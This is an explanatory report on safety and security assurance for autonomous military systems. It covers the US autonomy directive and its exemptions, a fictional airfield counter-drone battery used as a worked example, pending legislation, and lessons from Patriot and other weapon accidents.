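# Security and safety assurance for autonomous military systems

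## Autonomous military systems and what assurance means

An autonomous military system is a machine that carries out a task for an armed force without continuous human control. The task may be searching an area, driving a supply truck or firing at an incoming drone. Assurance means establishing with evidence that the machine will do what its users intend, stop when they tell it to, and keep working when an enemy interferes with it. Engineers have long done this for aircraft and missiles. Autonomy makes it harder, partly because a trained person no longer reviews the machine's output before it takes effect, and partly because much of the newer software is produced by statistical training on data, so reviewers cannot find its rules by reading the code.

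### Degrees of autonomy

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. The US military has its own definitions in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. These definitions classify weapons by what the operator still does, not by how advanced the technology is.

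The simplest weapons that act without an operator are merely automated, meaning they respond to a fixed trigger in a fixed way. For example, weight on the pressure plate of an anti-tank mine sets off the charge, whatever the source of the weight. The directive has no category for such devices and excludes mines.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. "Fire and forget" missiles are one example. The gunner of an American Javelin locks the seeker onto a particular tank, fires and takes cover while the missile steers itself. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank candidate targets, time the shot and guide the round, as long as a person selects the targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so an operator who sends a weapon to attack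 anything of a given type has left the selection to the weapon.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. The usual example is Israel's Harpy, a small aircraft that carries a warhead. It circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar's emissions, then dives on the source without anyone confirming that particular radar first.

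Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons, though people often think of them as only partly autonomous. Their design lets an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. One example is Phalanx, the radar-directed gun that protects US Navy ships against missiles. In its automatic mode, it searches for targets, tracks them and fires by itself while the crew watches and can stop it.

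Many writers express the same distinctions by describing a human as "in the loop" (approving each action), "on the loop" (watching, and intervening when necessary) or "out of the loop". These labels apply more to a moment of operation than to a machine, because a single system may pass through all three in one mission, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Testers therefore also have to examine the handovers, including the case where the system depends on a human intervening and the human does not.

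It is hard to say how much full autonomy has reached the battlefield, partly because definitions differ. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, states both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Its closest example is the V2U, a Russian drone. The two statements are compatible only if they use different definitions. A drone that picks its own target meets the US definition, but the paper's idea of end-to-end autonomy also requires the drone to plan its own route and choose how to strike.

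The definitions may soon change. President Trump ordered an updated directive in June 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CSIS wants the new text to cover the software that assigns targets to many drones at once, arguing that the lethal decision is increasingly made there rather than in the individual drone. Tan (2026) argues for a more modest update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

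### How fast automation is spreading

Uncrewed machines are already common in war. Drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, by CSIS's figures, and in October 2025 Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in its air campaign against Ukrainian cities. Most of these weapons are remotely controlled or use simple guidance. It typically takes three to six people to hit one target with a first-person-view drone (a small craft that its pilot flies by live video), and most uncrewed systems become useless once jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link to the operator. Both problems push armies towards autonomy, which could reduce the number of people needed and remove the need for the link.

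American spending plans have grown accordingly. The Pentagon set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, then requested about $54 billion for the group for fiscal year 2027. Congress may appropriate a different amount.

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a US Autonomous Warfare Command, to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment across all the services under a four-star commander, as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The dates come from a one-page memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described:

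| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force, and direct the services on career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's proposed authorities |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

A new unified command needs legislation. Without it, the secretary can delegate existing authorities, according to the memo. None of the milestones in the article concerns testing or safety, though one page is thin evidence of what the planners intend. The Army has meanwhile created its own autonomy command, as Demarest reported in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (2026).

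Pressure for speed also affects the approval process. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Hegseth's guidance on counter-drone weapons aims to reform the department's historically lengthy approvals for buying and fielding them. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, covered an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that some Pentagon projects with AI capabilities, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines.

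### Learned models and their errors

Autonomy means that someone has delegated a task to a machine, and artificial intelligence is one way of performing that task. Harpy and Phalanx both entered service before modern machine learning, and a weapon can still be autonomous without it. Newer systems, however, often use a learned model to recognise objects, which creates a large part of the assurance problem.

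A learned model is essentially a very long formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them. To build one that distinguishes drones from birds, developers collect images and have people label each one. A training program passes these labelled images, called the training data, through the formula and slightly adjusts the numbers whenever the output doesn't match the label. After many rounds, most outputs match. Developers never write a description of what a drone looks like, and no one can easily recover one from the final numbers.

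The model gives each new image a score, such as 0.93 for "drone", and somebody has to decide what score is high enough to act on. A false alarm occurs when a bird scores above this threshold, and a miss occurs when a drone scores below it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. A high score does not prove much by itself, because a simple classifier divides its score among the labels it has. If no weather balloon appeared in training, the classifier may give one a high score for "drone".

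Developers estimate error rates on labelled images that they kept out of training. The estimate applies to conditions like those in the images and can be badly wrong elsewhere, a problem called distribution shift. Military developers face more difficulty with this than most. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, realistic data on how an adversary will behave in a future conflict are unavailable, adversaries conceal and mislead, and vendors may withhold key data from government testers as proprietary.

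### A battery that defends a base

In a fictional example, a battery guards a military airfield against small attack drones. Its radar finds moving objects and follows each one as a "track". Cameras turn towards the track, and a learned classifier scores the picture as attack drone, friendly aircraft, bird or other. The battery can destroy drones in the air with small guided missiles called interceptors. One operator supervises from a console with a map, the camera pictures and a stop control. The base's own scout drones and helicopters fly in the same airspace, and a village lies beyond the fence.

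The battery has two modes. In approval mode, which is semi-autonomous, it proposes a target and waits for the operator to select it. In supervised mode, it launches at any track that scores above the threshold unless the operator stops it. The figures below are invented round numbers and describe no real weapon.

| Property of the battery | Value |
|---|---|
| Distance from the fence at which radar detects a drone | 5 km |
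| Distance at which the classifier can score it | 3 km |
| Distance at which the last useful launch occurs | 1 km |
| Speed of an attack drone | 50 metres per second |
| Interceptors ready to fire | 24 |
| Score for "attack drone" that permits a launch | 0.9 |
| Friendly aircraft that wrongly score above 0.9 | 1 in 100 |
| Attack drones that wrongly score below 0.9 | 5 in 100 |
| Time the operator needs to check one track | 8 seconds |
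| Wrong scores the operator catches, given that time | 9 in 10 |

An attack drone reaches the fence 100 seconds after the radar first detects it. The operator can use only 40 of those seconds, between the first score at 3 km and the last useful launch at 1 km, which is enough time to check five tracks.

If twelve attack drones arrive together, approval mode leaves at least seven of them with no interceptor in the air. Supervised mode can engage all those that score above the threshold, which is the military case for supervised autonomy. The drawback is that seven tracks would go unchecked even if the battery held every launch until the last useful moment.

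### Safety, security and assurance

Safety is freedom from unacceptable accidental harm, while security is resistance to deliberate interference by an adversary. A single event in an autonomous weapon can involve both safety and security.

Suppose a friendly scout drone is flying back to base. It works out its position from satellite navigation signals and radios that position to the battery, which looks for a radar track in the same place and marks it as friendly. If the reported position is wrong by two kilometres, the battery finds no track there, and the scout appears on radar as an unidentified object heading for the fence. If the classifier scores that object above 0.9, an interceptor launches. The operator's screen would look the same whether the cause was a faulty receiver on the scout, which is a safety problem, or an enemy transmitter imitating the satellites (spoofing), which is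 a security problem.

The Department of Defense directive counts human error, malfunctions and coding errors as causes of "failure", along with cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys. Any of these can lead to an unintended engagement, which is a use of force against something that the commander and operator did not mean to attack. Accidents and enemy action still need different analysis. Engineers can measure how often receivers break, and can usually treat breakdowns on separate drones as unrelated. An enemy chooses the moment and may spoof every scout in the air just as the attack arrives, so a failure rate from peacetime flying is very little help in estimating that risk.

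The directive's explicit aim is to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, so the battery cannot comply by never firing. Its designers must show both that it spares friendly aircraft and that it stops attack drones. Adjusting the launch threshold improves one at the expense of the other.

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system has the properties its makers claim. The Department of Defense guidebook distinguishes trust, an attitude that varies from person to person, from trustworthiness, a feature of the system that testers can measure more objectively. Good evidence identifies the conditions in which the battery works, those in which it does not, and those in which nobody yet knows whether it does. Testers can check a claim such as "In daylight and clear weather, fewer than 1 in 100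 of the base's own aircraft score above 0.9", and an opponent can try to break it, whereas "The classifier is reliable" is too vague to test.

### The operator as a layer of protection

In older weapons, much of the safety came from the operator. Operators spend years learning to recognise and avoid danger, and they apply a "sanity check" to whatever the instruments show. According to the guidebook, the human operator is "an independent layer of safety mitigation", and removing that layer shifts a great deal of responsibility from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

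The battery's figures show what the layer is worth. One friendly aircraft in 100 scores as an attack drone, and an operator with eight seconds to spare catches nine such mistakes in ten. Together they let through one in 1,000:

1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

If nobody checks a track, the rate returns to one in 100. To restore the rate of one in 1,000 without the operator, the designers need a classifier or other safeguard that is ten times better, and the testers need enough evidence to show that it is. A decision that an operator once made with the aircraft in view now depends partly on a threshold that an engineer set long before.

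The multiplication is valid only if the operator's errors are independent of the classifier's. An operator who studies the camera picture has separate grounds for doubt, but one who sees only a red symbol marked "attack drone" has just the classifier's output to go on and will probably catch far fewer than nine in ten of its mistakes. Time matters just as much. The guidebook gives missile defence as a case where a human presence may only appear to secure human judgement, because the operator has too little time to respond, trusts the system blindly, or refuses to trust it at all.

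Still, human operators are not a gold standard. The guidebook concedes that even when operators are highly trained, accidents with the department's systems kill multiple people every year and destroy millions of dollars' worth of equipment. A 2018 US government white paper, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, went further and argued that automated identification and engagement can make strikes more accurate, with less risk to civilians. That may well prove true of particular weapons in particular conditions, but it has to be shown for each weapon and set of conditions. This requires demonstrating that hazards are absent, which is much harder than finding one that is present.

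## The safety rules and approvals that apply

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the main rule on who must show this for an American weapon, and to whom. It applies throughout the department, from the first design to use in combat. A program office (the team that develops and buys a weapon) must find out whether the directive covers its system and, if so, whether senior officials must approve it.

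### What the directive covers and leaves out

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including armed vehicles with or without a crew and guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It applies whatever kind of force a weapon uses, so it covers a weapon that disables a drone with radio energy as well as a missile.

It does not cover cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms or anything else that is not a weapon system. It also excludes mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides manually, for instance by wire or laser.

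These exclusions depend on what a machine is, but an excluded machine can still cause a weapon the directive covers to fail. The scout drones at the fictional airfield are unarmed, so the directive does not apply to them. But if a scout reports a false position, the battery may shoot it down. Whoever assesses the battery has to catch that hazard, because nobody will review the scout under this directive.

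Planning software is a larger omission. A program that recommends targets to staff officers is not normally a weapon system, even if it strongly influences what they attack. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House version of this year's defence bill would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for such software. The directive's 2023 text does contain several testing requirements for AI inside a weapon, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is too sweeping when it states that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

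### What every covered weapon must satisfy

Every weapon under the directive must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate it. Testing must also provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon:

- works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses practicable countermeasures;
- completes engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended;
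- is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

The directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence. It assigns the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It also ties the standard of testing to how serious an unintended engagement or outside interference could be. A program office therefore has to propose a figure and defend it.

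A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the limits on time and area must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. Suppose the airfield's commander forbids interceptions over the village, and an attack drone turns towards the houses with an interceptor close behind. The operator needs eight seconds to check a track, and the interceptor may reach the village before then. The designers would therefore have to build in a way to abort, such as steering the interceptor into empty ground, and the testers would have to show that it works.

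Several other duties apply to all covered weapons. Engineers must follow the department's cybersecurity instructions and its system safety standard, Military Standard 882E. Lawyers must review whether the weapon is lawful. The controls must show trained operators what the system is doing, which actions are theirs and how to switch functions off. The armed services must certify that operators have had the right training.

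For weapons that use AI, testers also have to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. This helps when the battery's classifier starts mistaking a new type of friendly drone for an attacker. But retraining changes the system the testers examined, so the directive also calls for new tests after changes to make sure critical safety features still work.

### The two senior reviews

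Autonomous weapons outside a short list of exemptions need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering at the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment at the second.

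The first review mostly covers design and plans. Officials check that the design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that plans for testing exist and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. By the second review, the program office must demonstrate that operators can use the weapon properly, that the safety and security features are in place, and that engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data inputs or the way people use the weapon.

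The directive defines "fielding" as making a weapon available for operational use by any route, including a prototyping effort. A prototype therefore isn't exempt from review if troops are going to fight with it. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior reviews. The directive's separate duties on testing and legal review still apply. According to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress drafted a provision that would require notice of any such waiver within 30 days, including the reasons and expected duration. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a waiver provision in the defence act for fiscal year 2026.

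### Running the battery through the exemptions

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force.

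The last three may engage only materiel, meaning equipment and not people.

The battery's approval mode is semi-autonomous, but its supervised mode makes the whole system an autonomous weapon for review purposes. It therefore has to qualify under the exemption for defending installations. It easily meets most of the conditions, since drones are materiel, people work at the airfield, and a drone that arrives 100 seconds after detection is a time-critical attack.

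It is doubtful that the battery meets the supervision condition, which requires that the operator be able to step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. The battery has a stop control, but in an attack by twelve drones the operator leaves seven tracks unchecked and has no reason to stop the launches against them. The directive sets no minimum time for intervening. A program office could probably classify the battery as exempt just because it has the control, without showing that anyone can use it in a heavy attack.

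Small changes to the mission can change which rules and approvals apply. In each case in the table below, the battery keeps a mode in which it selects its own targets, unless otherwise noted.

| Change to the battery | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remove supervised mode and keep approval mode | No | The operator selects every target |
| Move the launchers away from the airfield and connect them by network | No | The exemption includes networked defence |
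| Escort uncrewed supply trucks on deployment | No | A separate exemption covers deployed uncrewed vehicles |
| Guard an unstaffed radar station | Yes | The installation has no personnel, and it is not a vehicle or vessel |
| Leave the console empty overnight | Yes | Nobody supervises |
| Jam drones and never fire, with nobody supervising | No | The force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| Attack the trucks that launch the drones | Yes, on the natural reading | Hunting launchers is not intercepting an attack |
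| Attack the launch crews | Yes | People are not materiel |

Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's design, testing and legal requirements. The department's acquisition guidance is also supposed to require program offices to record why they consider a weapon exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. An office that is unsure can have its service consult the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a panel that includes lawyers, testers and military planners.

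### When a change calls for a new review

Suppose the senior officials approve a version of the battery that attacks launch trucks in open desert. The approval covers later variants unless they differ substantially in their algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. Moving the battery to a town would change its operating environment, and letting it attack fuel tankers would change its targets. Enemy decoys that imitate civilian trucks might call for a new review even if the battery stayed the same, although the directive mainly addresses modified versions.

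No numerical threshold defines a "substantial" difference. Retraining the classifier on 1,000 more pictures might barely affect it or change its errors completely, so the size of the update is a poor measure of the difference. Comparing its mistakes before and after retraining, particularly on friendly aircraft and civilian objects, would be better.

These triggers apply to weapons that have already passed a senior review, and the original airfield battery never had one. Its developers could replace the whole classifier without senior review, as long as the battery's use still fit the exemption. They would have to test the new classifier, but no under secretary would see the results. Commanders, however, need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside the exemptions or to modify it to operate there.

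### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department said the 2023 revision left the core of the directive unchanged (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). It attributed the changes to new technology, internal reorganisation and a changed security environment.

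That description is fair for the two senior reviews, but the revision also added the department's 2020 AI principles, set up the working group and widened the exemptions. The 2012 version exempted supervised weapons that defended staffed installations and crewed platforms, as long as they did not select humans as targets. The 2023 version added networked defence and the protection of uncrewed vehicles.

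The 2023 text dropped an explicit safeguard. The 2012 text required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that a weapon would not start choosing new targets if it lost its communications link. The practical loss may be small, because a weapon intended to do this would count as autonomous under the 2023 definitions and would usually need senior review, but the old wording gave testers a specific failure to check.

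The 2023 version broadened the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined it as a use of force "resulting in damage" to something that operators did not intend to target. The new definition drops the reference to damage, so it also covers a case where the battery fires at a friendly scout and misses.

### Britain, NATO and China

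Britain organises its rules around AI, whereas the United States organises them around weapons. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to AI across British defence, including software that never controls a weapon. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to manage ethical, legal and safety risks throughout a system's life. JSP 936 would cover the target-recommending software that the American directive leaves out. It might not cover a weapon that selects targets by simple fixed rules, although Britain's ordinary weapons-safety and legal rules would still apply.

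NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, covering lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability, governability and bias. They give the allies a shared vocabulary but no approval process like the American one, so each member still approves its own weapons.

In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China described "unacceptable" weapons as having five features: they are lethal, act without human control throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, adding a stop button would make it acceptable. The paper is a diplomatic position and contains little about how Chinese officials approve weapons at home.

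Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties, which include Britain and China, to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The United States is not a party but carries out legal reviews under its own policy. A weapon that passes such a review may still be unreliable.

### The attempt to write the reviews into law

A directive is an internal rule that the Pentagon can rewrite. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed text for the fiscal 2027 defence bill that would make the review process a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The same text urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. It would also create a repository for incident reports and forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

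The committee's language largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June. It also includes much of a separate proposal by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Coons-Reed bill copies many passages from the directive, but it differs in ways that matter to a program office.

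| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Weapons | Weapons and other AI capabilities |
| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who decides | Three senior officials at each review | One under secretary, who consults the vice chairman before fielding |
| How long approval lasts | No expiry date | Three years |
| Supervised defence against sudden or massed attacks | Exempt when defending specified people and equipment | Exempt whatever the weapon defends |
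| Testing duty for exempt weapons | Yes | No |

The three-year limit is an improvement for learned systems, because an enemy's equipment and tactics can change a lot in that time even if the weapon does not. The bill's exemption provides less protection than the directive's, because the bill requires testing only for systems covered by its general policy, and exempt weapons fall outside that policy. The airfield battery would therefore be exempt from the bill's testing requirements as well as its reviews. Directive 3000.09 would still require testing, but only for as long as the Pentagon kept that requirement.

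The bill would also allow some weapons to operate without continuous human monitoring. The secretary would first have to review the weapon, find it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and notify Congress. A single defence committee could block the exception by objecting within 30 days.

### The dispute over "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Critics of the directive and the Arms Control Association say that its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no clear definition. This makes assurance harder, because a tester can measure how long an operator takes to stop a launch but cannot decide whether that is quick enough without knowing what judgement the operator is supposed to exercise. The definition would matter even more under the Senate text, which would ban lethal force by autonomous systems "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human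 judgment", as Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported.

The US government answered the complaint in *Human-Machine Interaction*, a paper it submitted to the United Nations talks in 2018. It argued that no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon and situation, and that judgement can include decisions about when, where and why to use a weapon as well as control of each shot. Britain similarly calls for "context-appropriate human involvement".

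The battery example supports the American argument. If the law required an operator to approve every target, most drones in a massed attack would have no interceptor fired at them. But an operator attacking a parked launch truck may have several minutes to study the picture and look for civilians, so a rule permissive enough for drone defense would be too permissive for that attack.

But this only shows that the level should vary between weapons, not that each weapon can do without a defined level. A program office could specify, for example, that the battery may operate in supervised mode only during a declared attack, in closed airspace, with no more than five tracks per operator. Testers could check those conditions, and commanders would know when they had broken them.

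Congress has tried to make the phrase more precise in two ways. The Coons-Reed bill sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment", but it defines the levels by how much danger a malfunction would pose to people. It does not specify what a human must do at either level, and both levels go through the same review. The Senate committee's text is more useful to a tester because it requires operator supervision, a way to intervene or end an engagement, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how the system selected targets.

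Even so, the battery could have every one of those features and still leave seven tracks unchecked, because the requirements don't include enough time for an operator to understand what is happening and act on it. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue more generally in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps in civilian protection remain despite the steps Congress is taking.

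### Where the directive and the bill stand

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement. The 2023 version therefore remains the working reference, but a program office should check the department's directives website before relying on it.

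The memorandum directs the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but the Senate text, if enacted, would stop the Pentagon from abolishing the reviews on its own. Small Wars Journal reported that Kelly's amendment, if it became law, would effectively override any attempt to remove human involvement.

The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, and negotiators released a compromise text on 8 December (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) noted that both chambers had released versions but had not settled all their differences.

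The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones, which could apply directly to a battery like the one at the airfield. Other sections cover autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and an alternative testing pathway for certain programs. No section heading in the bill's procurement and research titles mentions the senior reviews. A provision on them would most likely be among the later ones on acquisition policy, the area of law that the Coons-Reed bill would amend. Unless such a provision becomes law, the reviews are required only by a directive that the Pentagon has already been ordered to rewrite.

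## Past accidents and how to analyse hazards

Officials at a senior review can weigh only the dangers that somebody has already found. Engineers call the search for these dangers hazard analysis. The American Patriot air defence system is a good introduction to it, because Patriot has failed in opposite ways and investigators published much of what they learned. In 1991 a battery failed to fire at a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, and in 2003 Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, even though very little of the equipment involved in either year was broken.

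### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there never engaged it. The General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit for Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

When Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. It then processes radar returns only from that patch of sky, called the "range gate". If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system does not detect the object and the battery has no target.

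The system clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The digits run on forever, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it dropped the rest. Each tick therefore came out short by about 0.0000000954 of a second. The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

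100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

The auditors listed how far the error moved the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The last figure implies a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second. The audit elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the shift about 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because Patriot lost its target once the gate had moved by about 137 metres.

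On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Officials knew that a 50 percent shift would make the system lose a Scud, so they could have calculated a limit of 20 hours by simple proportion. They didn't, because they assumed that other crews never ran the system that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

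The Israelis had noticed the problem because they attached data recorders to their batteries. American commanders had recorders too, but left them off because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

Patriot's designers expected it to fight Soviet aircraft in Europe, moving often and running for only a few hours at each site. Under those conditions the rounding error was harmless. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place and ran for days against much faster targets. Nobody was responsible for noticing that an assumption behind the unchanged code no longer held.

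### The shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base, killing both people aboard. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic challenge, received no reply and fired.

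The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found eight contributory factors:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and a descending Tornado met them.
- The rules of engagement did too little to stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft in self-defence.
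- The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.
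- The crew had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Tornado did not answer in Mode 4, the encrypted version. Its transponder had probably lost power, a fault that the cockpit instruments might not show.
- The approach procedures for returning aircraft took no account of where the Patriot batteries were.
- The instructions to aircrew about flying without a working transponder were misleading.

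The missing Mode 1 codes may have made no difference that night, because the transponder could not have answered in either mode if the whole unit had lost power. The inquiry used "autonomous" to mean that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. The crew made the decision to launch.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. Both conclusions are compatible with the longer British explanation, but someone who read only the American account might conclude that a better transponder was the only fix needed.

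Less than two weeks later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory. These were two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the campaign, or 18 percent. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

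The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, cautioned that the data were often too limited to establish exactly why these incidents happened, but it identified three broad shortfalls. Mode 4 performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot and the other air defence systems did not reliably share what they detected. Finally, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but many friendly aircraft were flying over Iraq.

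In 30 days, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties and engaged enemy ballistic missiles nine times. If Patriot had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. An error rate that looks excellent in a specification can therefore still mean that a large share of the targets on the screen are friendly aircraft.

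Investigators disagree about the main cause. Hawley found that operational tests had revealed Patriot's misclassification problem before the war, but that developers had not fully fixed it and information about it had not reached operators' training. He blames a long series of decisions by designers, trainers and commanders, along with a culture of trusting the machine. *Machine Failing* (2024), which uses four military cases to study how software contributes to the risk of accidents, mainly blames procurement. It argues that the Patriot malfunction came from a disconnect between Army users and software contractors, and that a better organisational culture would not have prevented it. The test results fit both accounts, since they did not reach the people who could have acted on them.

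### The South African gun accident

In October 2007 an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla. It has not been established that a software fault made the gun fire out of control, though writers on autonomous weapons often present the accident that way. Press accounts have offered both software and mechanical explanations, and it is unclear how much the gun's automatic functions contributed to the shooting, so the accident is weak evidence about autonomy.

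An analyst can still learn from the accident without establishing its cause. The hazard is a loaded gun swinging towards people, and a physical stop that limits its traverse would protect them whether a software error or a broken part caused the swing.

### Military Standard 882E

Directive 3000.09 requires safety engineering in line with Military Standard 882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The standard sets out a process that runs from planning to the end of a system's life. Engineers identify hazards, assess the risk of each, choose and apply measures to reduce it, and check that the measures worked. An official then accepts any remaining risk.

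If a contract cites the standard without naming particular tasks, only the standard's definitions and general requirements are mandatory. The program office has to request more specialised tasks separately, such as analysing the hazards of several systems operating together. The fictional airfield would need that analysis, because a scout drone's false position report can lead the battery to shoot the drone down.

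Each hazard gets a severity category, based on the worst credible result:

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
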